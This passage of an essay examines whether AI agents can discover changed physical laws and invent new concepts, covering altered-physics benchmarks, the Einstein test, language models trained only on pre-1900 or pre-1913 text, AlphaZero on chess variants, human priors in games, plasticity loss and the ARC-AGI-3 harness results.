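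Agents can also notice an anomaly and explain it away. In a DiscoverPhysics world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce, but attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Such lapses seem to be common in scientific work by AI agents. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García and colleagues, 2026), cited by Wiemann and colleagues, analysed agents' written reasoning in eight scientific fields. It found that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of cases, sometimes even when they reached the right answer.

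Telling agents to take every oddity seriously would lead to more false discoveries. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports because they claimed an anomaly that wasn't there or explained ordinary behaviour without good evidence. DeepSeek Flash, for example, pushed a ball on a decorative grey tile and on the bare floor, saw it roll further on the tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so the difference may have come from its starting speed. The judge accepted all three of Astra's reports on this room.

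### Failing to test

An agent that notices something unexplained needs an experiment whose result depends on which explanation is true. In the room where balls swap colours, Astra saw a red and a blue ball collide twice. After the first collision each had the other's colour, and after the second each had its own colour back. Perhaps the balls exchanged colours, or perhaps any ball that is hit switches between red and blue. Both explanations predict the same result whenever a red ball hits a blue one, so Astra made two red balls collide. If balls switched colour when hit, both would have turned blue, but they stayed red.

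Opus 4.7 often failed to find such an experiment. In one run in the gravity world of DiscoverPhysics, the model concluded that a particle's inertia had no effect on its acceleration. It had never changed the inertia while keeping everything else the same, so it had no evidence either way. Experiments that couldn't separate competing explanations were classified as the main problem in 8 of Opus's 30 failed runs and 1 of GPT-5.5's 20.

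An experiment that contradicts an agent's hypothesis is useful only if the agent then revises the hypothesis. According to Wiemann and colleagues, Ríos-García and colleagues found that refuting evidence led agents to revise a belief in only 26 per cent of cases. An agent that is bad at revising its beliefs gains little from more experiments, because it will fit each new result into the explanation it already has.

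### Failing to find the right form

Some agents notice the effect and run reasonable experiments but never consider the right kind of law. Opus 4.7 judged this the main problem in 15 of the 50 failed runs, more than any other. The number is uncertain because Opus was classifying its own runs along with GPT-5.5's and had to pick a single cause for each. When it sorted the same failures by the stage where the reasoning went wrong, it attributed only 8 to never considering the right kind of law.

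One of the hardest worlds contains 30 fixed particles of three hidden kinds, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2. The first two kinds attract a test particle and the third repels it. If there are ten of each, the average strength is 2/3. From far away, the group then pulls about as hard as 30 identical particles of strength 2/3, so an agent that measures only from a distance will find that a single strength fits quite well. To see the difference, it has to release a test particle close to one of the fixed ones. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 did this, and they submitted a law with a single strength in all ten of their runs. In two runs, Opus worked out from its data that the particles differed but discarded the idea as overfitting.

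Combined laws cause similar trouble. Yang and colleagues had Astra design harder versions of some of their rooms and explore them. In one, the red ball follows the rule about the northward force, and the green ball copies any launch of the red ball twelve seconds later. Astra recorded that the red ball drifted and that the green one moved now and then, but it did not find either timing rule. It made no discoveries in the three new rooms, although its reports always passed the evidence check.

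The most revealing failure may be in the world with invisible particles, which has 20 visible particles and 10 hidden ones. Both kinds pull on whatever the agent releases. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 proposed in any run that there might be something it couldn't see. Opus made the visible particles stronger to account for the extra pull, and GPT-5.5 added a general force toward the centre. Adams and Leverrier had the same kind of evidence when they proposed Neptune. Both models must have read about that discovery and about dark matter, so they had the concept but failed to think of it when the evidence called for it.

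## Can a system trained on old science invent new concepts?

Adams and Leverrier already had the concept of a planet when they proposed Neptune. Einstein needed a new concept to explain Mercury's orbit, because no working theory of gravity contained the idea that mass curves space and time. We could test whether an AI system can come up with such an idea by training it only on what people knew beforehand.

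### The Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed a test of this kind and argued that passing it would be a strong sign of superintelligence. In a fuller version from 2026, developers first submit the system's design and training procedure. Experts then choose a historical breakthrough, gather what people knew before it, and make sure the system learns nothing discovered afterward. The system may ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results if scientists of the time could have obtained them. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

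Someone also has to tell the system what to work on, and hindsight can easily influence that instruction. The proposal warns against highlighting clues that look important only in retrospect. Yet for special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion at constant speed, one of its suggestions is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein derived that effect from his two postulates, so the question would give away part of the answer.

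Special relativity would be awkward to grade, too. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz defended the idea of the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move through it. Physicists before Einstein also had the formula for time in a moving frame, but Zahavy notes that Henri Poincaré called the result "fictitious time", while Einstein took it to be simply time. A system that found the right formulas but kept the ether might count as formally equivalent to Einstein and still lack his concept.

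Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a version with a cutoff of 1911. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test in which researchers would remove general relativity from the training data, supply only earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and see whether the system invents principles like Einstein's. The date matters because Einstein had the central idea in 1907 and published it in a review article. Unless the researchers also removed that article and the discussion of it, the system could read the idea instead of inventing it.

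### Why Zahavy thinks language models can't jump

Zahavy's argument starts from a letter Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine, in which he described discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience. Zahavy asks which kind of inference could make the jump.

Zahavy rules out induction because it needs errors to learn from, and Newton's theory made hardly any. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that a body's gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, equals its inertial mass, which determines how hard it is to accelerate. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century, according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). At that rate, the orbit takes about 8,400 years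 to drift by one degree. Zahavy expects that a system built to shorten its description of the data would have attributed the drift to an unseen planet, Vulcan, as astronomers did, because curved geometry complicates the theory before simplifying it.

Deduction can't supply its own axioms, which leaves abduction. Zahavy focuses on a form he calls manipulative abduction, which The Decoder explains in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Language models can pick the likeliest explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms, but Zahavy denies that they can invent one that nobody has yet put into words. He thinks Einstein did this by imagining what falling feels like. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of such invention because they have only text to work with. He hopes that simulated worlds in which an agent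 can act, such as DeepMind's Genie, will provide what text lacks.

### What Einstein reasoned, guessed and got wrong

The details of Einstein's work between 1907 and 1915 help show how much of it was a jump. In 1907 he pictured a man falling from a roof. Galileo knew that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, and it follows in one step that anything the man lets go of stays beside him.

Einstein then guessed that the equivalence goes further: no local experiment of any kind could show the falling man that he isn't at rest in empty space. The data didn't require this assumption, but it let him deduce new effects. Inside a box that accelerates upward through empty space, a ray of light hits the far wall slightly lower than it would if the box were at rest, so gravity must bend light as well. In a box three metres wide, accelerating as fast as objects fall on Earth, the ray drops by about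 5 × 10^-16 metres, less than the width of a proton.

The guess was right but incomplete. When Einstein used it in 1911 to calculate how much the sun bends starlight, he got the same value as a Newtonian estimate. The finished theory gives twice that value because it also includes the curvature of space. Astronomers first checked this prediction during the solar eclipse of 1919.

By 1912 Einstein had realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had already developed it, so the new step was to apply it to gravity. With Marcel Grossmann's help, he looked for equations that met several requirements (Zahavy counts seven). For instance, the energy of a gravitational field had to produce gravity of its own, and the equations had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak.

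After Grossmann's mistake led him and Einstein to discard equations that were nearly right, Einstein put together ten complicated ones with no clear geometric meaning. In late 1914 he convinced himself with a flawed argument that his theory was the only one possible. By the following summer he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and couldn't account for rotation. That November he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third derived Mercury's orbit correctly, and the fourth contained the final equations.

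Shalyt and colleagues write that Einstein did not build general relativity from data about Mercury. That is true of his 1907 idea, but by Zahavy's own account, Mercury was part of the case against Einstein's 1913 draft of the theory. Evidence mattered more in the later years than accounts of a purely conceptual leap suggest.

### Does the case show that language models are incapable?

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, and so could do most of the work Einstein did on the theory after 1907. The history supports him, since once the problem was well defined, the mathematician David Hilbert was also racing to find the final equations in November 1915.

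Zahavy also thinks a model could find a mistaken requirement by leaving out different combinations of requirements and seeing what happens. Seven requirements have only 128 possible subsets, so the search would be short. But it would catch Grossmann's assumption about static fields only if someone had listed that assumption as a separate requirement.

Zahavy even grants that an AI could have found a reason to look for a new theory of gravity. Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, while Maxwell's electromagnetism works through fields that take time to spread, and Zahavy compares spotting such a conflict to spotting a bug in a program. In his account, only Einstein's guess of 1907 still requires a jump.

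That guess had more evidence behind it than Zahavy allows. Newton's theory gives the right answer for every falling body if inertial and gravitational mass are equal, but it doesn't explain why they are. A system that only reduces its prediction errors would have no error to reduce here, but one that looks for unexplained exact coincidences would rank this one near the top. Einstein called the law that all bodies fall alike "uncommonly peculiar" and said that his idea gave it a deep meaning. The example therefore counts against searching for theories only by reducing prediction error, and a language model that learned by predicting text isn't limited to that method after training.

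The claim about bodily sensation is weaker still. Einstein had never stood in an accelerating box in deep space, and what he imagined happening there follows from laws in any physics textbook of the time. He reported that words played little part in his thinking, but another reasoner might reach the same result differently. Zahavy's paper doesn't experimentally compare systems with and without a simulated world to act in. The historical case supports the claim that fitting data more closely would not have produced general relativity, but it doesn't support the phrase "structurally incapable".

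Zahavy has better support for his claim that inventors need strong beliefs about how the world should be. The writer Ian Leslie compares such convictions to search heuristics, because they lead scientists to look for explanations that the data don't suggest. Michael Faraday believed that an orderly God had created nature, so he expected separate forces to have an underlying unity. Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole.

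Convictions of this kind can also mislead. When Einstein applied his equations to the whole universe in 1917, he found that they did not allow a universe that contains matter and stays the same size. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that he added a term to force a static solution, and that Edwin Hubble's observations of distant galaxies in 1929 showed that the universe is expanding. Deduction from known equations had led to a new concept, a universe that changes size, but Einstein's conviction made him reject it.

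### Models that stop reading in 1900 or 1913

A few researchers have begun to train language models on old text alone. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 22 billion tokens of text. He then trained it further on physics texts and conversations. For the version described in Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model receives evidence for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay and has to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain it.

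Physicists in 1900, by contrast, had thousands of results, and nobody had marked the few that would overturn classical physics. Hla gives the model those few and tells it that something is wrong with the old theory, so the exercise tests whether a model can respond to a contradiction but not whether it would notice one.

The training text also seems to run past 1900. Hla based his physics reasoning models on a version with additional texts dated up to 1905, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck explained blackbody radiation in December 1900 by assuming that matter emits energy in fixed amounts, so those texts may well discuss his solution. Hla later started again with stricter filtering, and Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". If the earlier model describes energy as coming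 in fixed amounts, nobody can tell from its answer whether it derived the idea or learned it from the training text.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were more careful to keep later text out. They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Old books pick up new text when libraries scan them, so the researchers removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Teaching a model to answer questions can also let in later text, because developers usually use answers written by modern people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues accepted only answers made up of words from a passage in an old document, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

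They then checked the cutoff with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025. They calculated each model's surprise from the probability it assigned to a description of each event and its year. If a 100-byte description has a probability of 2^-150, for example, the surprise is 1.5 bits per byte. Models trained on historical text showed more surprise for events after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed about the same surprise for events from all periods.

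This is good evidence that the cutoff broadly holds, but it can't rule out a small leak. A single misdated page on relativity would hardly change the averages, but it might be all a model needs. Leaks have turned up in other projects. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a model whose training text is supposed to stop at the end of 1930, could name the American president of 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from before 1876, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

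### Why neither failure nor success says much yet

Models trained on old text are also weak. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice science questions from school tests. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

| Model | Training text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
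| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions probably depend on later discoveries or modern vocabulary, which is unfair to the older models. Even so, a model that does little better than chance on school science will not discover general relativity, and its failure is almost no evidence about language models in general. Suppose a model this small would fail 99 times in 100 even if a much larger one of the same kind could succeed. Seeing it fail then lowers the odds that the larger one could succeed by only 1%.

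Larger models need more old text, and there isn't much of it. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens. *Introducing talkie* describes it as the largest model of this type that its developers knew of and says they were already training a stronger one. Talkie has the best scores of the three historical models, but it also has a known leak, and every new source of text has to go through the same filtering. Language is another limit, because TypewriterLM learned only from English, while much of the physics that Einstein read and wrote was in German.

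Researchers can avoid the shortage of text by using a modern model and disguising the question, which lets them test the strongest systems available. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms and asks a model to reconstruct the solution. But the answers appear many times in the training data of those systems, and rewording hides an idea's name while leaving its structure in place. For example, anyone who has heard of Darwin will recognise evolution in a puzzle about things that copy themselves with small random changes and make more copies than can survive, even if the puzzle never uses the word. A correct answer rules out the simplest kind of recall, where a model completes a familiar phrase, but the model may still have recognised the idea.

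An experimenter therefore has to choose between a weak model trained on almost nothing about the discovery and a strong one trained on detailed accounts of it. Tests set in worlds with invented laws avoid both problems, and Shalyt and colleagues recommend them alongside historical tests. But a designer has to write the hidden law, so existing concepts will usually be able to express it.

### What AI systems have contributed to physics so far

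Systems trained on today's physics can also work on unsolved problems, whose answers can't have leaked into the training data. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three groups. Category A covers new solutions and predictions, such as forecasts of the weather or a protein's shape. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They find AI contributions in A and B but none in C.

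Very few physicists have made a category C discovery, so a few years without one from AI is weak evidence about what AI can do.

Their explanation for the gap differs from Zahavy's. They think AI systems can already be creative and cite two mathematical results from 2026: the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by Anthropic's model Fable. They argue that new ideas are easy to produce, and that the rare skill is judging which ones will be worth years of work. Scientists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so a model has little to learn it from. Training also pushes models toward the consensus of a field, while Einstein held on to an unpopular idea for most of a decade.

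The agents in the altered-law worlds failed in both ways, since they sometimes discarded a correct idea and sometimes never came up with one.

Induction can still achieve a lot when data are plentiful. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that physicists gave fairly simple AI methods the data on particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the methods found the organising patterns behind dozens of them. Theorists had needed decades to identify those patterns, but unlike the Abu Dhabi researchers, they had not known that there were any to find.

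Calculation is also becoming less of an obstacle. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics errors, and most of the problems came from faulty questions and grading. One of the researchers, John Sous, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can run research from start to finish, which includes encountering something confusing and building a model to explain it.

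The most ambitious attempt so far concerns quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining general relativity with quantum mechanics. On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal describes gravity in empty space, gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones, and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for the entropy of black holes. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt.

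A finished paper doesn't show which ideas came from Chandrasekaran and which from Astra, so it would be hard to count as a machine's discovery even if it held up. Recovering known results also proves less than predicting new ones. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit without any adjustment, but as Science 2.0 points out, physicists still wanted a prediction they could check. They were able to check one during the eclipse of 1919.

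## How much must an agent relearn when the rules change, and at what cost?

Engineers kept using Newton's equations to build bridges after observations of the 1919 eclipse supported Einstein's theory, because the two theories give almost the same answers at everyday speeds and sizes. An agent can't keep relying on the old rules when its surroundings begin to obey different ones. It has to notice the change, identify the new rules, and recompute the plans and heuristics that depended on the old ones, and it acts badly until it has finished.

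The chess player whose knights secretly change has to learn how they now move, what they are now worth, and which of her openings still make sense. She loses games while she learns.

How soon an agent notices a rule change depends partly on how likely it thought one was. Suppose it put the odds of a change at one in a million, and each new observation is twice as probable under the changed rules as under the old ones. It needs 20 observations before a change looks as likely as not, because 2^20 is about a million. An agent that starts with odds of one in a thousand needs only 10, but it will raise more false alarms.

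The agent needs about 20 bits of information, equivalent to 20 yes-or-no answers, to identify the new law among a million equally likely candidates. A noiseless experiment with four equally likely outcomes supplies 2 bits, so ten of them could be enough. A yes-or-no test that gives the wrong answer 32 per cent of the time supplies at most 0.1 bit, so the agent would need about 200. At one a day, the noiseless experiments would take ten days and the noisy tests more than six months. In practice it will usually take longer, because few experiments divide the remaining candidates so evenly.

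A slow search also prolongs the period of bad decisions. If each decision made under the old rules loses a little, the total loss is roughly the loss per decision times the number of decisions. An agent can reduce this loss by acting cautiously or waiting, but waiting also causes losses, and some mistakes are fatal even if made only once.

### AlphaZero under nine new sets of rules

An experiment with AlphaZero isolates the work of recomputing a strategy after the rules change. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had the program learn nine variants of chess that each change a single rule. One variant forbids castling, another counts stalemate as a win, another lets pawns also move sideways, and another lets players capture their own pieces. The researchers gave AlphaZero the new rules, so it didn't have to notice that a rule had changed or work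 out which one, and its bad moves during practice did no harm.

For each variant, the researchers trained a new network from random weights, so it kept none of the original network's knowledge. Training ran for a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each step. Each position in the practice games was sampled an average of 0.12 times, which implies about 34 billion positions, or some 250 million games of typical length. According to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, the hardware and settings were the same as for the original AlphaZero. DeepMind (2018) reported that the original program learned chess in about nine hours, so retraining was quick even though it took an enormous number of games.

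To see how the new rules changed the pieces' values, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts the winner from the number of pieces each side has. The table gives these values in pawns. In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board.

| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
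| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Knights, bishops, rooks and queens move as before in all four games, but they lose value in the last two because pawns are stronger. A player who remembers that a knight is worth three pawns would refuse to trade it for two, while AlphaZero often makes that trade when pawns can move sideways. Changing the rule for one piece therefore made the remembered values of all the others wrong.

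A rule change affects some parts of a player's knowledge more than others. When stalemate counts as a win, the openings hardly change, but some endgames that used to be draws become wins. When pawns can move sideways, the Chigorin Defence, a slightly inferior but playable opening in normal chess, lost every game in a small sample, although the position didn't look especially dangerous to humans. A player would struggle to predict which parts of her knowledge to distrust.

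The old network would still have been a useful starting point for some variants. Tomašev and colleagues sampled openings that the retrained networks favoured and calculated the probability that the network for normal chess assigned to them. When stalemate counts as a win, the old network gave each move about 88 per cent of the probability that the new one did, on a geometric average over the first 20 half-moves. The figure was about 52 per cent without castling and 36 per cent when pawns could advance only one square. Some of this shortfall is harmless, because the old network assigns some probability to moves that are now illegal, which a player who knows the rules would exclude.

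New kinds of moves cause more trouble. The old network gives a sideways pawn move no probability, yet these moves made up 11.4 per cent of moves in the variant that allows them. An agent that relied on its old habits to choose which moves to consider would never consider sideways pawn moves. The study doesn't show how much faster AlphaZero could have learned by starting from the old network, because the researchers didn't try it. They also had no independent opponents to measure the new networks' strength, and relied partly on the judgement of the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

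### How much people depend on familiar cues

People usually learn a new game without hundreds of millions of practice rounds. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's existing knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which a figure must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, and they told players nothing about the goal. Then they changed the graphics to remove one kind of cue at a time, and had 120 new people play each version.

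| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
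| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

The deaths directly measure how badly players acted while learning. Each death only meant a restart, so a person could die forty times and keep playing. Many people gave up on the hardest version even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, and several who finished said they had done so only by memorising it.

Misleading pictures slowed players down more than plain blocks did, so a wrong heuristic can slow someone down more than having none. With plain blocks, players had to find out what each object did, but when spikes looked like ice cream and the key looked like something dangerous, they also had to unlearn what the pictures suggested.

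Dubey and colleagues also tested two changes that sound more drastic. In one version they rotated the whole picture by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, and in another they reversed the arrow keys. Each change raised the average time to only about 3 minutes. These results are weak evidence that people cope easily with new physics, because a player who tilted her head would see the rotated game much as it was before, and the key reversal is a single change that a player can discover by pressing one key. When the researchers combined reversed gravity with randomly reassigned keys and no visual cues, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

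Removing the visual cues did not noticeably slow a learning program that lacked these expectations. On a smaller game, the program needed about 4 million actions either way, while people needed about 3,000 with normal graphics and 6,500 without the cues. Even without the cues, people were about 600 times as efficient as the program, probably because they still expected things like solid objects and consistent controls.

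Expectations can also stop people from exploring. In another game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found rewards hidden in the empty space and collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

Inverted vision is a better test of learning under a rule that a person already knows. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down, for eight days in his longer experiment. He knew from the first minute what the lens did, but he still reached in the wrong direction and had to think about ordinary movements. Over the following days he learned to get around with few mistakes. In later experiments some people learned to cycle with inverting goggles, though several reported that the world never came to look upright. Stratton didn't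 have to discover what had changed, so almost all of his difficulty was in rebuilding habits and making mistakes while he did so.

### Networks that forget and networks that stop learning

When Stratton took off his lens, the room looked bewildering for some hours, but he soon regained his old skills. A neural network that trains on new rules may lose its old skills altogether, because training adjusts the same weights that stored them and the new examples don't penalise the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Tomašev and colleagues avoided it by training a separate network for each chess variant. Another common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which takes storage and extra computation.

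Loss of plasticity is a different problem: a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the weights drift so that this happens for every input, the neuron receives no correction signal and keeps outputting zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also attributes the loss to weights that grow too large and neurons that come to represent fewer distinct features. The survey reports that Dohare and colleagues found in 2024 that standard networks lost all their plasticity within a few million training steps on a changing series of tasks.

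Larger networks may only postpone the loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examined language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters as they learned a series of languages. After enough training, the models became worse at learning Vietnamese, which the researchers had held back as a test. Larger models lasted longer before this happened, but the gain was less than proportional to their size. If the delay grew with the square root of size, for instance, a model 100 times as large would last only ten times as long. The models also lost plasticity when the mix of languages stayed the same, so an agent could lose some of its ability to relearn before any rule changes. These trends may not hold for today's largest models, which are far bigger than the ones in this study.

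The survey groups the remedies into three kinds: periodically resetting part of a network, redesigning its architecture, and continual backpropagation, which replaces the least useful neurons a few at a time during training. *Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning* (2026) takes the architectural approach, using neurons whose response curves the network can adjust as it learns. None of these remedies is yet standard for large language models. They also don't automatically prevent forgetting, since a new neuron can learn quickly but retains nothing of what the old one had learned.

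Language models can avoid both problems by writing down what they learn instead of changing their weights. Chandra and colleagues used this approach in the puzzles and altered worlds described earlier. Notes from easier puzzles raised the success rate on the harder catapult puzzle, which the model had not practised, from 11 to 44 per cent. The notes are easy to change if the rules change again, but they help only if the software around the model keeps them and shows it the right ones. Some skills, such as Stratton's reaching, are also hard to put into words.

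### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they didn't know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

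Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. AlphaZero's training method is the learner, and a finished chess network is a skill program. New rules can make the network almost useless without making the training method any worse. But Chollet judges intelligence by learning efficiency, and by that standard a method that needs hundreds of millions of games is not very intelligent, however well its networks play. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a useful tool and does not claim it is the only correct one.

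The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to measure this kind of efficiency. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player had to discover in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished it. The foundation's claim that people can solve every game therefore means that some people solved each one, though many did not.

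An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, it scores (h/a)^2, up to a cap. With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs but doesn't measure how much computation it uses.

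The number of actions includes both exploring the game and carrying out a plan. To estimate how many actions exploring takes, the foundation compares people's best first attempts with the fewest actions that a player who already understands the game would need. Of the four burdens of a rule change, this difference covers identifying the rules and acting badly in the meantime. Noticing the change adds little to it, since everyone knows from the start that the game is new.

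When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. In one run with that harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

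### What the gap between the harnesses shows

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on OpenAI's memory system with reasoning switched off. That is 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness, so the extra score did not come from longer reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also removed the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 40 pictures. The model had to keep working out the game afresh while losing the earlier evidence. When OpenAI kept the reasoning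 and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its paid features help, but ARC Prize found a large gap in its own tests too. Much of what looked like slow learning was evidently repeated relearning of the same rules. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and because every company's models can use it. That is reasonable to test, but the score then reflects both the ability to discover rules and the ability to keep good notes. Comparisons across models also need to use the same harness. Sol's score of 7.8 per cent should be compared with Astra's 62.7, although news reports often compare it with the 99.9.

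The way a game presents information also matters. *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text games with hidden rules, rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the original benchmark, cleared every level of all five text versions. This suggests that some of the original difficulty lay in reading the pictures. But the public games are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores, the text versions weren't exact copies, and a model can clear a level inefficiently.

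A model can also do part of this learning in advance, during training. The foundation warns that developers could train models on huge numbers of generated games like those in the benchmark, and it suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's correct code for colours, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. If a model has practised on many similar games, a high score partly measures that practice, and the model may learn much more slowly in a different kind of game.

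Astra's results are still strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience, at least in small, predictable worlds with definite goals. The cost of its 99.9 per cent run averaged about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, compared with about $13 for a human attempt before bonuses. In the simulated room where nobody mentioned that a law had changed, Astra failed to report the change in most of its runs.

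### What survives a change of laws

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, objects hold together, move and bounce in roughly familiar ways. Chollet argues that people are born expecting objects to move as connected wholes, to go on existing, and to affect one another only by touching. He points out that evolution can build in only what has stayed stable over very long periods. A world with different laws might break any of these expectations. Newton's gravity breaks the expectation about touch because it acts at a distance, but people learned to use it.

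Mathematics would survive any change of physical law, because a proof depends only on its axioms. Some of it might become useless, as flat-space geometry would in strongly curved space, but its theorems would still follow. The experimental method should also survive as long as the new laws are stable. An agent could still change one thing at a time, repeat measurements, and look for a test where two explanations predict different results. Search and planning would carry over too, since a program can compare plans under any rules it can simulate.

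Perception is more fragile because people and camera-based systems estimate shape from shadows, distance from apparent size, and material from how a surface shines. If light behaved differently, these cues could mislead an agent before it began to reason. It would then have to relearn how to interpret what it saw while still relying on misleading cues, much as the players in Dubey's study did when empty space looked like a platform.

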